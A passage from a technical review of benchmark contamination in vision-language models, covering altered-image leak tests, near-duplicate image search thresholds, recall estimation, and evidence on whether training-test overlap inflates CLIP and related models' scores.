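Image generators still have trouble with text and complicated shapes, so the fourth step removed many items. That left 440 of RealWorldQA's 765 questions and 495 of MMStar's 1,500.

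Park and colleagues contaminated LLaVA-1.5 7B and Qwen2-VL 7B by fine-tuning them on the benchmarks for one to three passes. They trained each model with four methods, from adjusting a small set of added weights to updating the whole network. The table shows accuracy on the retained original items and their altered versions. For three passes, it gives the range across the four methods.

| Model and benchmark | Clean: original / altered | Contaminated: original | Contaminated: altered |
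|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, RealWorldQA | 52.1% / 56.4% | 70.2–79.6% | 44.8–52.1% |
| LLaVA, MMStar | 37.8% / 69.3% | 50.7–55.2% | 37.0–39.0% |
| Qwen2-VL, RealWorldQA | 70.5% / 71.4% | 85.2–93.2% | 40.5–61.6% |
| Qwen2-VL, MMStar | 62.0% / 78.2% | 91.5–98.0% | 44.0–67.5% |

The test flagged all 48 contaminated versions, including those trained for a single pass, and did not flag either of the clean models. It also flagged all 48 versions trained on paraphrased questions, although the smallest drop was four questions out of 440.

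Park and colleagues compared their method with three others. The first withholds the image, as Chen and colleagues did. The second rotates the options and counts a question as correct only if the model gets it right in every order. The third replaces the wrong options with answers to unrelated questions, which should make the item easier for a clean model. The table shows how many of six contaminated versions of LLaVA each method detected.

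| Method | RealWorldQA | MMStar | Needs a clean model for comparison? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the picture | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | No |
| Withholding the image | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 | Yes |
| Rotating the options | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 | Yes |
| Unrelated wrong options | 5 of 6 | 0 of 6 | No |

Withholding the image did not reveal contamination in a model version trained on MMStar for three passes. Its accuracy rose from 37.8% to 50.7% with images but fell from 19.4% to 8.7% without them. The model may have reproduced memorized answers only when given the image.

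These leaks were very large. In a more realistic experiment, Park and colleagues mixed RealWorldQA into LLaVA's usual 665,000 fine-tuning examples, where it made up about 0.1% of the data, and trained for one pass. The model scored 51.8% on the original items, slightly less than the clean model, and 50.0% on the altered ones. The method flagged the model, but the difference was only eight questions, which could easily be chance. The clean model's score of 56.4% on the altered items is stronger evidence, but the method is supposed to work without a clean model.

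### Other reasons for failing an altered item

A model can get an altered item wrong because the new picture is confusing or the new question is harder. Park and colleagues reply that their clean models did better on the altered items than on the originals. Four other models that they assumed to be clean, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, also did better on the altered RealWorldQA items. But the smallest improvement was 0.7 points, so slightly harder pictures could have produced a false alarm.

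Making the altered items easier reduces false alarms but can hide leaks. Clean LLaVA scored 31.5 points higher on the altered MMStar items than on the originals. If a leak raised its original score by 5 points and lowered its altered score by 20, the model would score 42.8% on the original items and 49.3% on the altered ones, and it would pass the test.

Intensive training on a few hundred questions may also make a model worse at reading pictures in general. If so, the contaminated models would fail the altered items partly because of this damage and not only because they had memorised answers. Comparing them with a control model trained just as intensively on unrelated questions would separate the two effects.

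Xu and colleagues show why such controls matter. They tested whether medical models had memorised the published order of the items in PathVQA, a set of questions about pathology images. The result at first suggested a leak, but a non-medical baseline model produced the same result, and they concluded that the release order had caused it. They also advise against treating results from two other common measures as evidence of a leak without a baseline from outside the field.

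A model can also pass an altered item despite having trained on the original. Park and colleagues trained LLaVA to describe 500 images, then tested it on similar images with different details. Training raised accuracy on the new images from 76.9% to at least 85.8%, and the method missed three of the twelve contaminated versions, all trained for a single pass. Song and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in MM-Detect. Passing such a test is therefore poor evidence that the training data was clean, though it is better evidence that the model can do the task, which may be what readers of a benchmark score want to know.

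Altered items can also leak once someone publishes them, but they are cheap to replace. For 1,000 items, Park and colleagues estimate less than $1.50 for the descriptions, less than $2 for automatic checking, and 15 to 20 seconds per picture on one graphics processor. The automatic check is stricter than a person. On RealWorldQA, it kept 294 pictures and the researchers kept 440, with 253 in both sets.

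## How well image matching works and where to set the threshold

Most of the approaches described so far depend on image search. To remove every version of a test picture, apply the joint rule, or link images whose metadata doesn't connect them, a developer needs a search that recognises edited copies. Ramos and colleagues measured how well ordinary embeddings do this, using copies they made themselves.

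### A search for known copies

The test used Flickr30k, which has 31,783 photographs. Ramos and colleagues picked 5,000 at random as queries and searched the whole collection for each one, first with the unedited photograph and then with edited versions. They made four kinds of edit:

- flips, and rotations by 45, 135, 225 or 315 degrees
- crops of 20, 50 or 100 pixels from every side
- blurring, added noise, and shrinking to 128 or 256 pixels
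- conversion to grey, inverted colours, and red, green or blue tints

Ramos and colleagues compared three encoders: CLIP, DINOv2 and a ResNet, an older type of network, trained on ImageNet. They first measured how often the original ranked as the most similar image in the collection. All three encoders scored 100% on unedited photographs. CLIP also did well after crops, horizontal flips, added noise and resizing. DINOv2 did best on colour changes but poorly on crops, flips and rotations, which they describe as the most common edits among images that datasets share. This is a concern for the joint rule in *20/20 Vision Language Models*, whose image stage uses the same version of DINOv2.

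Ranking the original first is an easy standard, because every query had an original to find. Most test images have no copy in the training data, but some unrelated picture will still rank first. A search therefore usually needs a threshold for what counts as a match, and Ramos and colleagues tested two thresholds with CLIP.

| Threshold | Unedited copies found | Edited copies found | Share of unrelated pairs that matched |
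|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100% | 16% | at most 2.08 × 10^−7 |
| 0.98 | 100% | 8% | 0 |

The 5,000 queries form about 159 million pairs with photographs other than their originals, so a rate of 2.08 × 10^−7 means about 33 false matches. Ramos and colleagues chose strict thresholds to be confident in each leak they reported, and they acknowledge that their counts may be too low.

The 16% figure depends on the mix of edits, and 11 of the 18 were flips, rotations or colour changes. Websites resize pictures far more often than they rotate them by 135 degrees, so the search may find a larger share of the copies on the web.

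The low rate of false matches may not carry over to larger collections either. LAION has about 407 million images, so at the same rate each test image would have about 85 false matches. But the search flagged at most 11% of any benchmark's images, so false matches must be rarer in LAION or concentrated on a few pictures. Some still occur, since Ramos and colleagues report that matches scoring between 0.95 and 0.98 often show the same person or object in different poses, so they are different photographs rather than edited copies.

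### Why the area under the curve was still 0.98

Ramos and colleagues also report an area under the curve of 0.98 for edited copies, which seems hard to reconcile with finding only 16% of them. The curve plots the share of copies found against the share of unrelated pairs that match as the threshold falls. The area under it is the probability that a random copy is more similar to its original than two random unrelated images are to each other.

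Suppose most edited copies have similarities between 0.75 and 0.95, and most unrelated pairs have similarities between 0.4 and 0.7. Almost every copy then scores higher than almost every unrelated pair, so the area under the curve is close to 1. But a threshold of 0.95 still misses most of the copies.

Lowering the threshold finds more copies but also matches more of the 159 million unrelated pairs. If 0.1% of those pairs matched, the search would return 159,000 false matches and at most 5,000 real ones. Keeping false matches below 5,000 requires a false positive rate under about 0.003%. Rates that low cover only 0.003% of the ROC curve's width, so they have almost no effect on the area under the curve. The area could be 0.98 even if the search found no edited copies at those rates.

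One way to avoid setting a threshold is to use only the ranking. *MoLE* selects the 20 nearest test images for closer inspection, however low their similarity. This works because a benchmark is small enough for the matching image to appear among those 20.

### Thresholds from different encoders

A similarity of 0.9 can indicate a copy when the encoder is a copy-detection model but only a vague resemblance when it is CLIP, because training spreads the embeddings of copy-detection models more widely.

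*DataComp* compared Yokoo's ISC21 model with CLIP on data from the competition that Yokoo's model had won. At a threshold of 0.604, Yokoo's model had a precision of 90% and a recall of 80%. CLIP reached the same precision at a threshold of 0.96, but with a recall of only 2%. *DataComp* also tested how well the two models found edited copies of about 140,000 evaluation images among 560,000 other web images. Yokoo's model did better on almost every kind of edit, except extreme changes to a picture's proportions. At high recall, CLIP would have removed more than twice as much data as Yokoo's model.

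Even a single encoder can give different results for the same picture. Ramos and colleagues found that LAION's published CLIP embeddings didn't fully match those from CLIP's official software, so they had to rescale their query images to compensate. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, reports that changing only the resizing method could give two versions of a picture of fur or stripes a surprisingly low similarity score.

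Developers also set different thresholds for different purposes. *DINOv2* (2023), which describes the network of the same name, used SSCD with a threshold of 0.6 to remove repeated images from its training data and 0.45 to remove images that resembled benchmark images. *GPIC* (2026), which describes a collection of permissively licensed pictures for training image generators, found that pairs with SSCD similarities between 0.95 and 0.9625 could still be visibly different, so its developers set a higher limit for removing an image because of a single match. *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?* (2026), an audit of data for models that grade captions, used SigLIP, an encoder similar to CLIP, and found on inspection that pairs above 0.99 were recompressed copies of the same photograph.

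| Encoder | Threshold | Source | What a match leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yokoo's ISC21 model | 0.604 | *DataComp* | Remove the training image |
| SSCD | 0.45 | *DINOv2* | Remove training images that resemble a benchmark image |
| SSCD | 0.6 | *DINOv2* | Remove repeated training images |
| SSCD | 0.8 | *ViCLIP-OT* | Remove the test image |
| SSCD | 0.95 | Wiedmann and colleagues | Flag the training image but keep it |
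| SSCD | 0.9625 | *GPIC* | Remove the lower-resolution image |
| CLIP | 0.98, and 0.50 for the text | *Kwai Keye-VL Technical Report* | Remove the training sample |
| DINOv2 | 0.95, if the text also matches | *20/20 Vision Language Models* | Remove the training document |
| DINOv2 | 0.995, for the image alone | *20/20 Vision Language Models* | Remove the training document |
| SigLIP | 0.99 | *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?* | Count the image as a copy |

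The Keye team used the same CLIP threshold at which Ramos and colleagues detected only 8% of edited copies. Unless the team's version of CLIP behaves very differently, its filter for the later training stages probably missed most edited copies of test images.

A developer can calibrate a threshold instead of borrowing one. Xu and colleagues took 5,000 images from their collection of medical figures and found each one's nearest neighbour in the rest of the collection. They set the threshold so that only 1% of the 5,000 images had a neighbour close enough to count as a match. The resulting thresholds were 0.982 for one SigLIP network and 0.985 for another.

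The two networks flagged 19.8% and 4.2% of the SLAKE scans, compared with the roughly 1% each would have flagged if the scans had been like the rest of the collection. Almost all the matches inspected were false. Scans of the same body part look far more alike than a random mix of medical figures, so a developer should set the threshold using images of the same kind as the test images.

### Checking the matches by eye

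*Aligning Forest and Trees in Images & Long Captions* (Woo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used Yokoo's model with DataComp's threshold to look for 25,417 test images in the training data of a model that matches images with long captions. The search returned 1,195 pairs. The researchers inspected them and confirmed that 15 test images (0.06%) had leaked. Without the inspection, they might have reported an overlap of up to 4.7%.

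The same model and threshold had 90% precision in DataComp's comparison. Precision was so much lower here because it depends on how many copies there are to find. Suppose 10,000 of the competition's 50,000 queries were edited copies. At 80% recall and 90% precision, the search would find 8,000 copies and return about 890 false matches. If only 50 queries were copies, it would find 40 and still return about 890 false matches, so precision would fall to about 4%. Real training data is much more like the second case, at least when a benchmark shares no image source with it.

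The check in *Flamingo* is harder to interpret because it counts only exact duplicates, while the search was meant to find edited copies. Of the 1,314 potential duplicates in Flamingo's web-page data, 125 were exact. The other 1,189 could be edited copies or look-alikes, so precision could be anywhere from about 10% to 100%.

When there are too many matches to inspect, a developer can report a range. *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?* gives the share of test samples with an exact match, and a second figure that also counts near-duplicates, which have a SigLIP similarity above 0.97 and almost the same caption. For one test set both figures were 43.3%, so the choice of threshold did not affect the result.

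### Estimating how many copies a search misses

Inspecting the matches a search returns can't show its recall, because the copies it missed aren't among them. To count the missed copies directly, Woo and colleagues would have had to compare every training image with every test image, about 680 billion pairs.

Researchers who remove duplicates from text have the same problem. *SEDD* (2025), which describes software for this task, notes that web-scale collections have no labelled answers to check against. Instead, researchers compare a fast search with a slower, more thorough one on a small sample. *FOLD* (2026) reports that a standard tool found 92% of the duplicates that an exhaustive comparison found among 3 million documents. Exhaustive comparison is impractical for much larger collections because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of documents.

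Such a figure covers only the above-threshold matches that the fast search misses. Copies that fall below the threshold are missed too, so overall recall is the share of copies above the threshold multiplied by the share of those that the fast search finds. If these shares are 80% and 92%, overall recall is about 74%.

*Pixelis* (2026), on a system that reasons about images and video, proposes inspecting a random sample of pairs after filtering to estimate how many near-duplicates remain. This works only if near-duplicates are fairly common among the pairs sampled. If 1,000 random pairs contain none, the true rate is probably below 0.3%, but 0.3% of 680 billion pairs is about 2 billion. Sampling pairs just below the threshold is more informative because those pairs are more likely to include missed copies.

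Planting copies is a more direct way to estimate recall:

1. Choose 1,000 images of the same kind as the test images that don't already occur in the training data.
2. Edit them as websites do, for example by resizing, recompressing, cropping or adding a logo.
3. Hide the edited copies in the training data and run the complete search against the originals.
4. Count how many copies the search finds, then delete all of them.

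If the search finds 800, its recall is about 80%, with a standard error of 1.3 points. If the same search also finds 40 real leaks, the best estimate of the total number of leaks is 40 / 0.8, or 50.

DataComp ran this kind of test with ImageNet, using unedited copies, which are the easiest to find. The recall estimate depends on which edits are tested, and nobody knows the true mix of edits on the web. Confirmed leaks don't show that mix, because they consist mostly of edits that the search handles well. It's therefore better to report recall separately for each kind of edit than as a single average.

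### Deleting from the training data or from the test set

Ramos and colleagues recommend removing leaked images from the training data. If that is impossible, for example because the model has already been trained, they recommend removing them from the test set instead. The best threshold depends on which set the images are removed from.

Let p be the probability that a flagged pair is a real copy, M the cost of leaving a leak in place and F the cost of deleting an image by mistake. Deleting is worthwhile if pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which means

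p > F / (F + M)

Losing one image from a large training set hardly matters. If missing a leak does 1,000 times as much harm as losing a training image, the developer should delete any image with more than about a 0.1% chance of being a copy. In a small test set, wrongly deleting an item may do as much harm as missing a leak, in which case the developer should delete only images that are more likely than not to be copies.

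Woo and colleagues could have deleted every flagged training image without inspection and lost at most 0.004% of their 26.9 million training images. Deleting every flagged test image could have removed 4.7% of the test items, nearly all of them by mistake. Because they inspected the flagged pairs, they had to remove only 15 test images. They then rescored their own model and two others on the remaining test images, which kept the comparison fair.

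A loose threshold can discard a lot of training data. The DINOv2 team linked similar images into groups and deleted every group that contained a benchmark image, which reduced the training data from 1.1 billion images to 744 million. Some of the deleted images may have resembled a benchmark image only through a chain of intermediate ones. The team could accept this loss because it had collected so many images. The GPIC team used a much stricter definition of a duplicate because its permissively licensed images are costly to obtain.

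*ViCLIP-OT* is the clearest example of how deleting matches from the test set makes accuracy estimates less precise. It removed 401 of the 558 test images in KTVIC, its Vietnamese benchmark, leaving 157. At an accuracy of 50%, this raises the standard error from about 2.1 percentage points to 4.0.

Vietnamese training data is scarce, but the researchers could have kept the whole test set by deleting the matching training images instead. If each of the 401 test images had matched a single training image, this would have removed at most 401 of the 9,088 training images, or 4.4%. It would have removed more if some test images had several matches, or if the researchers had also wanted to keep all of KTVIC's training split for testing, since 2,464 of its 3,769 images matched too.

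The threshold of 0.8 doesn't seem much too loose, because the same search found no matches for the 3,600 images in another benchmark, Crossmodal-3600. Still, a person could check the 401 matches in a few hours and return any wrongly flagged images to the test set.

Deleting test images also changes what the benchmark measures. The 157 remaining images are the ones least like the training data, so they may be harder than the deleted ones.

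## Whether overlap in web-scale pretraining data raises scores

A test image that appears in the training data may not raise the score, because a photograph from the web usually comes with nearby text from the page rather than the benchmark's answer. Developers of large image models have mostly concluded that this kind of overlap has little effect on scores. Ramos and colleagues disagree, because they measured much higher accuracy on overlapping images than on the rest.

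Much of the evidence concerns CLIP and its open-source copies, which learn to match pictures with captions. To classify a picture, a developer writes a caption for each category, such as "a photo of a tabby cat", and CLIP picks the caption whose embedding is closest to the picture's. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because the model was not trained on the benchmark's own labelled examples. If a test photograph appeared in the training data with the caption "tabby cat asleep", training moved its embedding towards the right answer, whereas a caption like "Milo on Sunday morning" moved it towards text unrelated to the benchmark's categories. CLIP went through its 400 million image-caption pairs 32 times, so it had many chances to memorise either caption.

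### CLIP's overlap and clean subsets

OpenAI's researchers could have removed test images before training, as the *DataComp* team later did. They decided against it because a developer would need to know every future benchmark in advance, or retrain the model whenever a new one appeared. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* instead measures the effect of the overlap on 35 datasets, in four steps:

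1. Run a duplicate detector on the test images, inspect the closest training images by eye, and choose a threshold for each dataset that gives few false matches.
2. Put the test images above the threshold in an overlap subset and the others in a clean subset.
3. Subtract accuracy on the clean subset from accuracy on all the images. The difference is the estimated inflation.
4. Use a binomial test to check whether accuracy on the overlap subset is higher than chance would explain.

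The binomial test assumes that overlap has no effect, so the model has the same chance of success on every image. Suppose accuracy is 60% on the clean subset, and the model gets 70 of 100 overlapping images right. If its true rate on those images were also 60%, it would do at least this well about 2.5% of the time. That would normally count as significant, but testing many datasets will produce some results like this by luck. The researchers therefore applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual limit of 5% by the number of tests. With 26 tests, the limit is 0.19%, so the model would need 75 correct answers out of 100.

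Nine of the 35 datasets had no detected overlap with CLIP's training data. Most of the nine contain synthetic or specialised images, and two contain pictures newer than the training data. Across all the datasets, the median overlap was 2.2% and the average 3.2%. Overlap raised accuracy by an estimated 0.1 percentage points or more on only seven datasets, and only two of those increases remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

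Dividing the inflation by the share of overlapping images gives the gap in accuracy between the two subsets. The table shows this gap for the dataset with the largest inflation and the one with the largest overlap.

| Dataset | What the model must identify | Overlap | Inflation | Gap between subsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birdsnap | Species of bird | 12.1% | 0.6 points | about 5 points |
| Country211 | Country where the photograph was taken | 21.5% | 0.2 points | about 1 point |

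Country211 and CLIP's training data both draw on the same collection of Flickr photographs. The researchers read the captions of the duplicates and found that many didn't mention the location. That would explain why so much overlap had so little effect. Captions of bird photographs may name the species more often, which would fit the larger gap on Birdsnap.

Some of the other gaps come from false matches. Many of the overlapping images in Kinetics-700, a dataset of video clips, were black frames between scenes. Black frames all match one another and don't show the action being classified, so accuracy was about 20 points lower on the overlap subset. In CIFAR-100, whose images are tiny, many matches were different birds or planes that looked alike at that size. These false matches dilute the overlap subset with images CLIP had never trained on, which hides part of any real gain.

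The test also misses moderate effects when few images overlap. In the example with 100 images, if a leak raised the model's true accuracy on them from 60% to 70%, the corrected test would miss it about five times in six. A non-significant result is therefore weak evidence that memorisation had no effect on the overlapping images. There is stronger evidence that overlap hardly changed the overall scores, because even a 20-point gap on 2.2% of the images adds only 0.44 points.

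### Cleaning the training data or cleaning the test set

CLIP's developers could cite an earlier Google paper, *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (2017), which reports near-duplicates of 5,536 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images in JFT-300M, Google's private collection of 300 million labelled images. Removing those 5,536 images from the validation set barely changed the results.

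In *Big Transfer (BiT)*, Kolesnikov, Beyer and colleagues (2019) trained one model on all of JFT-300M and scored it with and without the test images that had near-duplicates there. They trained another after removing those near-duplicates, fewer than 50,000 images, from JFT-300M. Before scoring, they fine-tuned both models on each benchmark's own training split. The table gives accuracy on five benchmarks.

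| Benchmark | Test images with near-duplicates | All training data, all test images | All training data, cleaned test set | Cleaned training data, all test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 6,470 | 87.8% | 87.9% | 87.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 435 | 99.4% | 99.3% | 99.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 491 | 93.6% | 93.4% | 93.5% |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 600 | 96.8% | 96.4% | 96.6% |
| Oxford Flowers | 412 | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.6% |

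Neither remedy changed any score by more than 0.4 points, even though 13% of the ImageNet validation images had near-duplicates in the training data. On ImageNet, cleaning the test set suggests that the duplicates lowered accuracy by 0.1 points, while cleaning the training data suggests that they raised it by about 0.3. The results could conflict if the duplicated images were harder than average, or if the models trained before and after cleaning differed by chance. Kolesnikov and colleagues report how much accuracy varied between fine-tuning runs, but not between pretraining runs.

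*LiT* (2021) describes a similar retraining experiment with image-caption pairs. The researchers removed 2.6 million training pairs whose images matched about 76,000 test images. Average zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet over three runs stayed at 70.2%. But they trained only the text encoder on the image-caption pairs. The image encoder had already been trained, on data put through the same filter, and stayed fixed. The experiment shows that the text encoder gained nothing from the matches, but it can't show whether an image encoder would memorise them.

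*Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning* (2022), on OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, reports the same conclusion after removing duplicates from test sets. A search with pHash found about 1% of most benchmarks' images in LAION-400M, but 3.80% of ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions, and 5.15% of ImageNet-Sketch. Removing these images changed accuracy from 89.32% to 89.21% on ImageNet-R and from 66.57% to 66.59% on ImageNet-Sketch. These changes imply that accuracy on the duplicated images was about 3 points higher than on the rest of ImageNet-R, and almost the same as on the rest of ImageNet-Sketch.

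This evidence is weaker than it looks because the researchers searched for copies in LAION-400M, but the model they scored had trained on LAION-2B, a separately collected set more than five times as large. Some of the images they counted as clean must have had copies in LAION-2B. They also note that pHash produced false matches on plain backgrounds, which are common in sketches.

### A 14-point gap and a 0.64-point change

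Ramos and colleagues compared seven widely used datasets, using the two CLIP thresholds described earlier. LAION contained exact or near duplicates of 1.81% of Flickr30k's images, 4.59% of COCO's test images, 4.64% of ImageNet's, 10.67% of OpenImages' and 9.60% of those in TextCaps, a set of captioned pictures that contain writing. They then tested a LAION-trained OpenCLIP model on ImageNet's validation images.

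| ImageNet validation images | Number | Zero-shot accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 50,000 | 54.18% |
| With an identical counterpart in LAION | 271 | 60.15% |
| With a near-identical counterpart | 2,281 | 67.65% |
| All except those 2,281 | 47,719 | 53.54% |
| Random sample of the same size | 2,281 | 54.84% |

The model was 14.11 points more accurate on images with a near-identical counterpart than on the rest. These images make up 4.56% of the validation set, so the gap raises the overall score by 0.0456 × 14.11, or 0.64 points, almost the same as the largest inflation found for CLIP. The two camps draw opposite conclusions partly because they look at different numbers. A difference of 0.64 points is too small to affect whether OpenCLIP can classify photographs, but it could change the order of two closely matched models if only one had trained on LAION.

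Memorisation alone doesn't explain the results for identical images. A model should remember an exact copy at least as well as a slightly different picture, yet the gap for identical images is only 6 points. The accuracy on the 271 identical images has a standard error of about 3 points, but chance alone would rarely make it so much lower than the accuracy on near-identical images. Many of the near-identical matches are different photographs of the same person or object. Any large collection contains images similar to a teapot photographed from the usual angle on a white background, and a good model would probably recognise the teapot without having trained on any of them.

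The pattern reverses on retrieval. Ramos and colleagues had the same model find the right caption for a Flickr30k photograph among 31,783 captions. They compared photographs with and without a counterpart in LAION, using ten samples of 200 photographs for each group. The model ranked the right caption first for 45.6% of photographs with an identical copy and 36.0% of those without one. For near-identical counterparts, the figures were 34.9% and 33.1%, a difference well within the variation between samples.

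Ramos and colleagues also noticed that results varied less between samples of leaked photographs, and suggest that the model's familiarity with them made it more consistent. A simpler explanation is that the samples contained mostly the same photographs. The paper's leakage rates imply that only about 230 Flickr30k photographs have an identical copy in LAION, and each of the ten samples contained 200. The gap of nearly 10 points depends on those 230 photographs, which make up only 0.7% of Flickr30k, so it would add less than 0.1 points to a score on the whole dataset.

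### Copies with a different label

If the text paired with a copy of a test image affects scores, a copy with the wrong text should lower them. Ramos and colleagues found such a case within ImageNet, whose training split labels every image with a category. They tested two standard networks, ResNet50 and ResNet152, on validation images that also appear in the training split.

| Counterpart in the training split | Images | ResNet50 | ResNet152 |
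|---|---|---|---|
| Identical, same label | 11 | 100% | 100% |
| Identical, different label | 778 | 29.2% | 30.7% |
| Near-identical, same label | 812 | 96.1% | 95.4% |
| Near-identical, different label | 868 | 31.0% | 32.3% |

Overall accuracy was 80.4% for ResNet50 and 82.8% for ResNet152. Of the 789 exact copies, 778 had a different label in the training split, and the networks misclassified about 70% of those 778. Excluding all 789 copies raised ResNet50's accuracy to 81.2%, so the copies had lowered its score.

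The BiT experiments independently support this. When Kolesnikov and colleagues trained only on ImageNet and removed 879 duplicated images from the validation set, accuracy rose from 80.3% to 81.3%, so the model must have classified only about a quarter of those images correctly.

These images would be difficult even without a copy in the training data. A photograph of a desk with a computer on it could reasonably be labelled "desk" or "monitor", and a network that picked at random between two plausible labels would be right half the time. Accuracy of about 30% is well below that, so the networks probably memorised many of the training labels. Counting how often they predicted the training label would show this more directly.

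### Are copied images easier?

All the comparisons between leaked and clean images have the same weakness: the two groups may differ in difficulty. People copy pictures that are clear, attractive and typical of their subject, and those are the pictures that a model finds easiest. Let L and C again be accuracy on the leaked and clean images, and L₀ the accuracy that the model would have had on the leaked images if it hadn't trained on them. The gap then has two parts:

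L − C = (L − L₀) + (L₀ − C)

The first part is the effect of the leak and the second is the difference in difficulty. Only the first part inflates the score, by p(L − L₀). Ramos and colleagues measured L and C but not L₀, so the table shows how their result would split for three possible values of L₀.

| L₀, accuracy without the leak | Gap due to the leak | Gap due to easier images | Inflation from the leak |
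|---|---|---|---|
| 53.54% | 14.11 points | 0 | 0.64 points |
| 60% | 7.65 points | 6.46 points | 0.35 points |
| 67.65% | 0 | 14.11 points | 0 |

Ramos and colleagues included a random sample of the same size as a control, and the model scored 54.84% on it. This rules out the possibility that small subsets just have erratic scores. But a random sample contains images of average difficulty, and the model would have scored about the same on it in all three rows of the table, so the control can't show whether the leaked images are easier than average.

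*Data-Centric Lessons To Improve Speech-Language Pretraining* (2025) uses a similar control for spoken questions. The researchers removed contaminated questions from each test set and compared the fall in accuracy with the fall after removing the same number at random. On a set of 300 questions, the model trained on one data mix showed a significant drop. They attribute this to contamination but conclude that its effect was minor overall. The same drop would also occur if the contaminated questions were easier than the rest.

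Leaked items can also be harder than average, in which case the comparison understates the effect. In the audio experiment by Weck and Serra, the model retrained without the duplicates did worse on the affected test items than on the test set as a whole. Training on the duplicates had hidden how difficult these items were.

Retraining without the matches measures L₀ directly, because a model that never trained on the images then scores them. The comparison model should lose an equal number of other training images, so that both models train on the same amount of data. *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?* includes such controls for data with human ratings.

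Researchers have used a second model in this way to look for memorization in CLIP. Their test for "déjà vu", described in *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* (2024), uses two CLIP models, only one of which was trained on a particular image and its caption. For each model, they find the public images whose embeddings are closest to the caption's and use them to guess which objects the training image contains. If the guesses are better with the model trained on the image, that model has memorized something about it. The tests found that CLIP models memorize objects the caption didn't mention. A model can therefore memorize details of an image even if it was trained on the image without the answer to a test question, although recovering objects isn't the same as scoring higher on a benchmark.

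*Evaluating the fairness of task-adaptive pretraining on unlabeled test data* (2024) reports a controlled experiment on text, comparing language models that differ only in their extra pretraining data. One model trained on the test texts without their labels, and the other on the same amount of other text from the same task. Both then learned the task from the same labelled examples and took the same test. Across 25 classification tasks, the extra pretraining helped, but using the test texts gave no consistent advantage over using other texts.

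### Retraining CLIP without similar images

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) ran the most relevant retraining experiment with images. They first made the same kind of comparison as Ramos and colleagues. A CLIP model trained on LAION correctly classified 69% of the ImageNet-Sketch drawings that had a duplicate in LAION, but only 35% of those least similar to anything in it. They then removed similar images from the training data and trained new models from scratch.

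For each test image, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training split, then deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the test image than that one. For example, if the closest ImageNet photograph to a drawing of a violin had a similarity of 0.6, they deleted every LAION image whose similarity to the drawing was above 0.6. This removes exact copies and many pictures that only resemble a test image.

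The baseline model was trained on a deduplicated version of LAION with about 200 million images. The table compares it with models trained after pruning that data for one test set at a time.

| Test set | Training images removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | 377,340 | 62.12% | 62.12% |
| ImageNet-V2, newly collected photographs | 274,325 | 54.16% | 53.83% |
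| ImageNet-A, photographs chosen to be difficult | 138,852 | 21.68% | 21.63% |
| ObjectNet, objects at unusual angles | 266,025 | 44.80% | 42.80% |
| ImageNet-R | 5,735,749 | 72.63% | 68.28% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8,342,783 | 48.61% | 43.22% |

The drop in ObjectNet accuracy is probably due to chance. Their search had found no near-duplicates of ObjectNet in LAION, and accuracy fell by at least 1.4 points whichever test set they pruned for, so the first model seems to have scored high on ObjectNet by luck.

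On ImageNet's validation set, removing the similar images made no difference. This is the best evidence that the gap found by Ramos and colleagues comes mostly from easier images, but it isn't conclusive. Models pruned for ImageNet-A, ImageNet-V2 or ObjectNet scored 0.2 to 0.4 points higher on the validation set than the unpruned model, so scores can differ this much even when pruning removes no leak. An inflation of 0.64 points would be only slightly larger. Mayilvahanan and colleagues had also removed repeated pictures from LAION beforehand, and a model is less likely to memorise a photograph that occurs once than one that occurs many times.

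Comparing the two models on the leaked images alone would be a more sensitive test, but Mayilvahanan and colleagues report accuracy only on whole test sets. If memorisation caused the whole 14-point gap, accuracy on those 2,281 images would fall by about 14 points after retraining, far more than chance could explain.

Which images count as leaked would also matter. A search using a larger CLIP encoder found near-duplicates in LAION for only 70 of the 50,000 validation images. The pHash search for OpenCLIP found about 510, and Ramos and colleagues found over 2,000, most of which may not strictly be copies.

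The falls on ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R are too large to be chance, but copies probably don't account for most of the fall on ImageNet-Sketch. Only 3.1% of its drawings had a near-duplicate in LAION. Even if the model had classified all of these correctly before pruning and none afterwards, they would account for only 3.1 points of the 5.4-point fall. If accuracy on them fell from 69% to 35%, the level for the least similar drawings, they would account for about one point. The rest must come from removing the other eight million images, many of them presumably drawings of the same kinds of object.

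Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that similarity to the test images can't be the main reason for CLIP's success. In a second set of runs, they added ImageNet's training images to LAION and pruned in the same way. The model scored 44.78% on ImageNet-Sketch, whereas they would expect a model trained only on ImageNet, with the same validation accuracy, to score about 14%.

*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) objects that this pruning left many other drawings and paintings in the training data. The researchers trained a classifier to separate natural photographs from renditions, and used it to build a set of 57 million natural photographs from LAION. CLIP models trained on this set did much worse on renditions. The researchers call the cause "domain contamination", meaning that the training data contained the style of image that was supposed to be new to the model in the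 test. This is a problem for anyone who uses ImageNet-Sketch to show that CLIP copes with new styles, but not for someone who only wants to know whether CLIP recognises sketches.

*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) also attributes part of CLIP's success on ImageNet-V2 to overlap, because accuracy fell when the researchers removed overlapping images from that test set. Retraining on data pruned for ImageNet-V2 is more informative here. It lowered accuracy by only 0.33 points, which suggests that the images removed from the test set were mostly easier ones.

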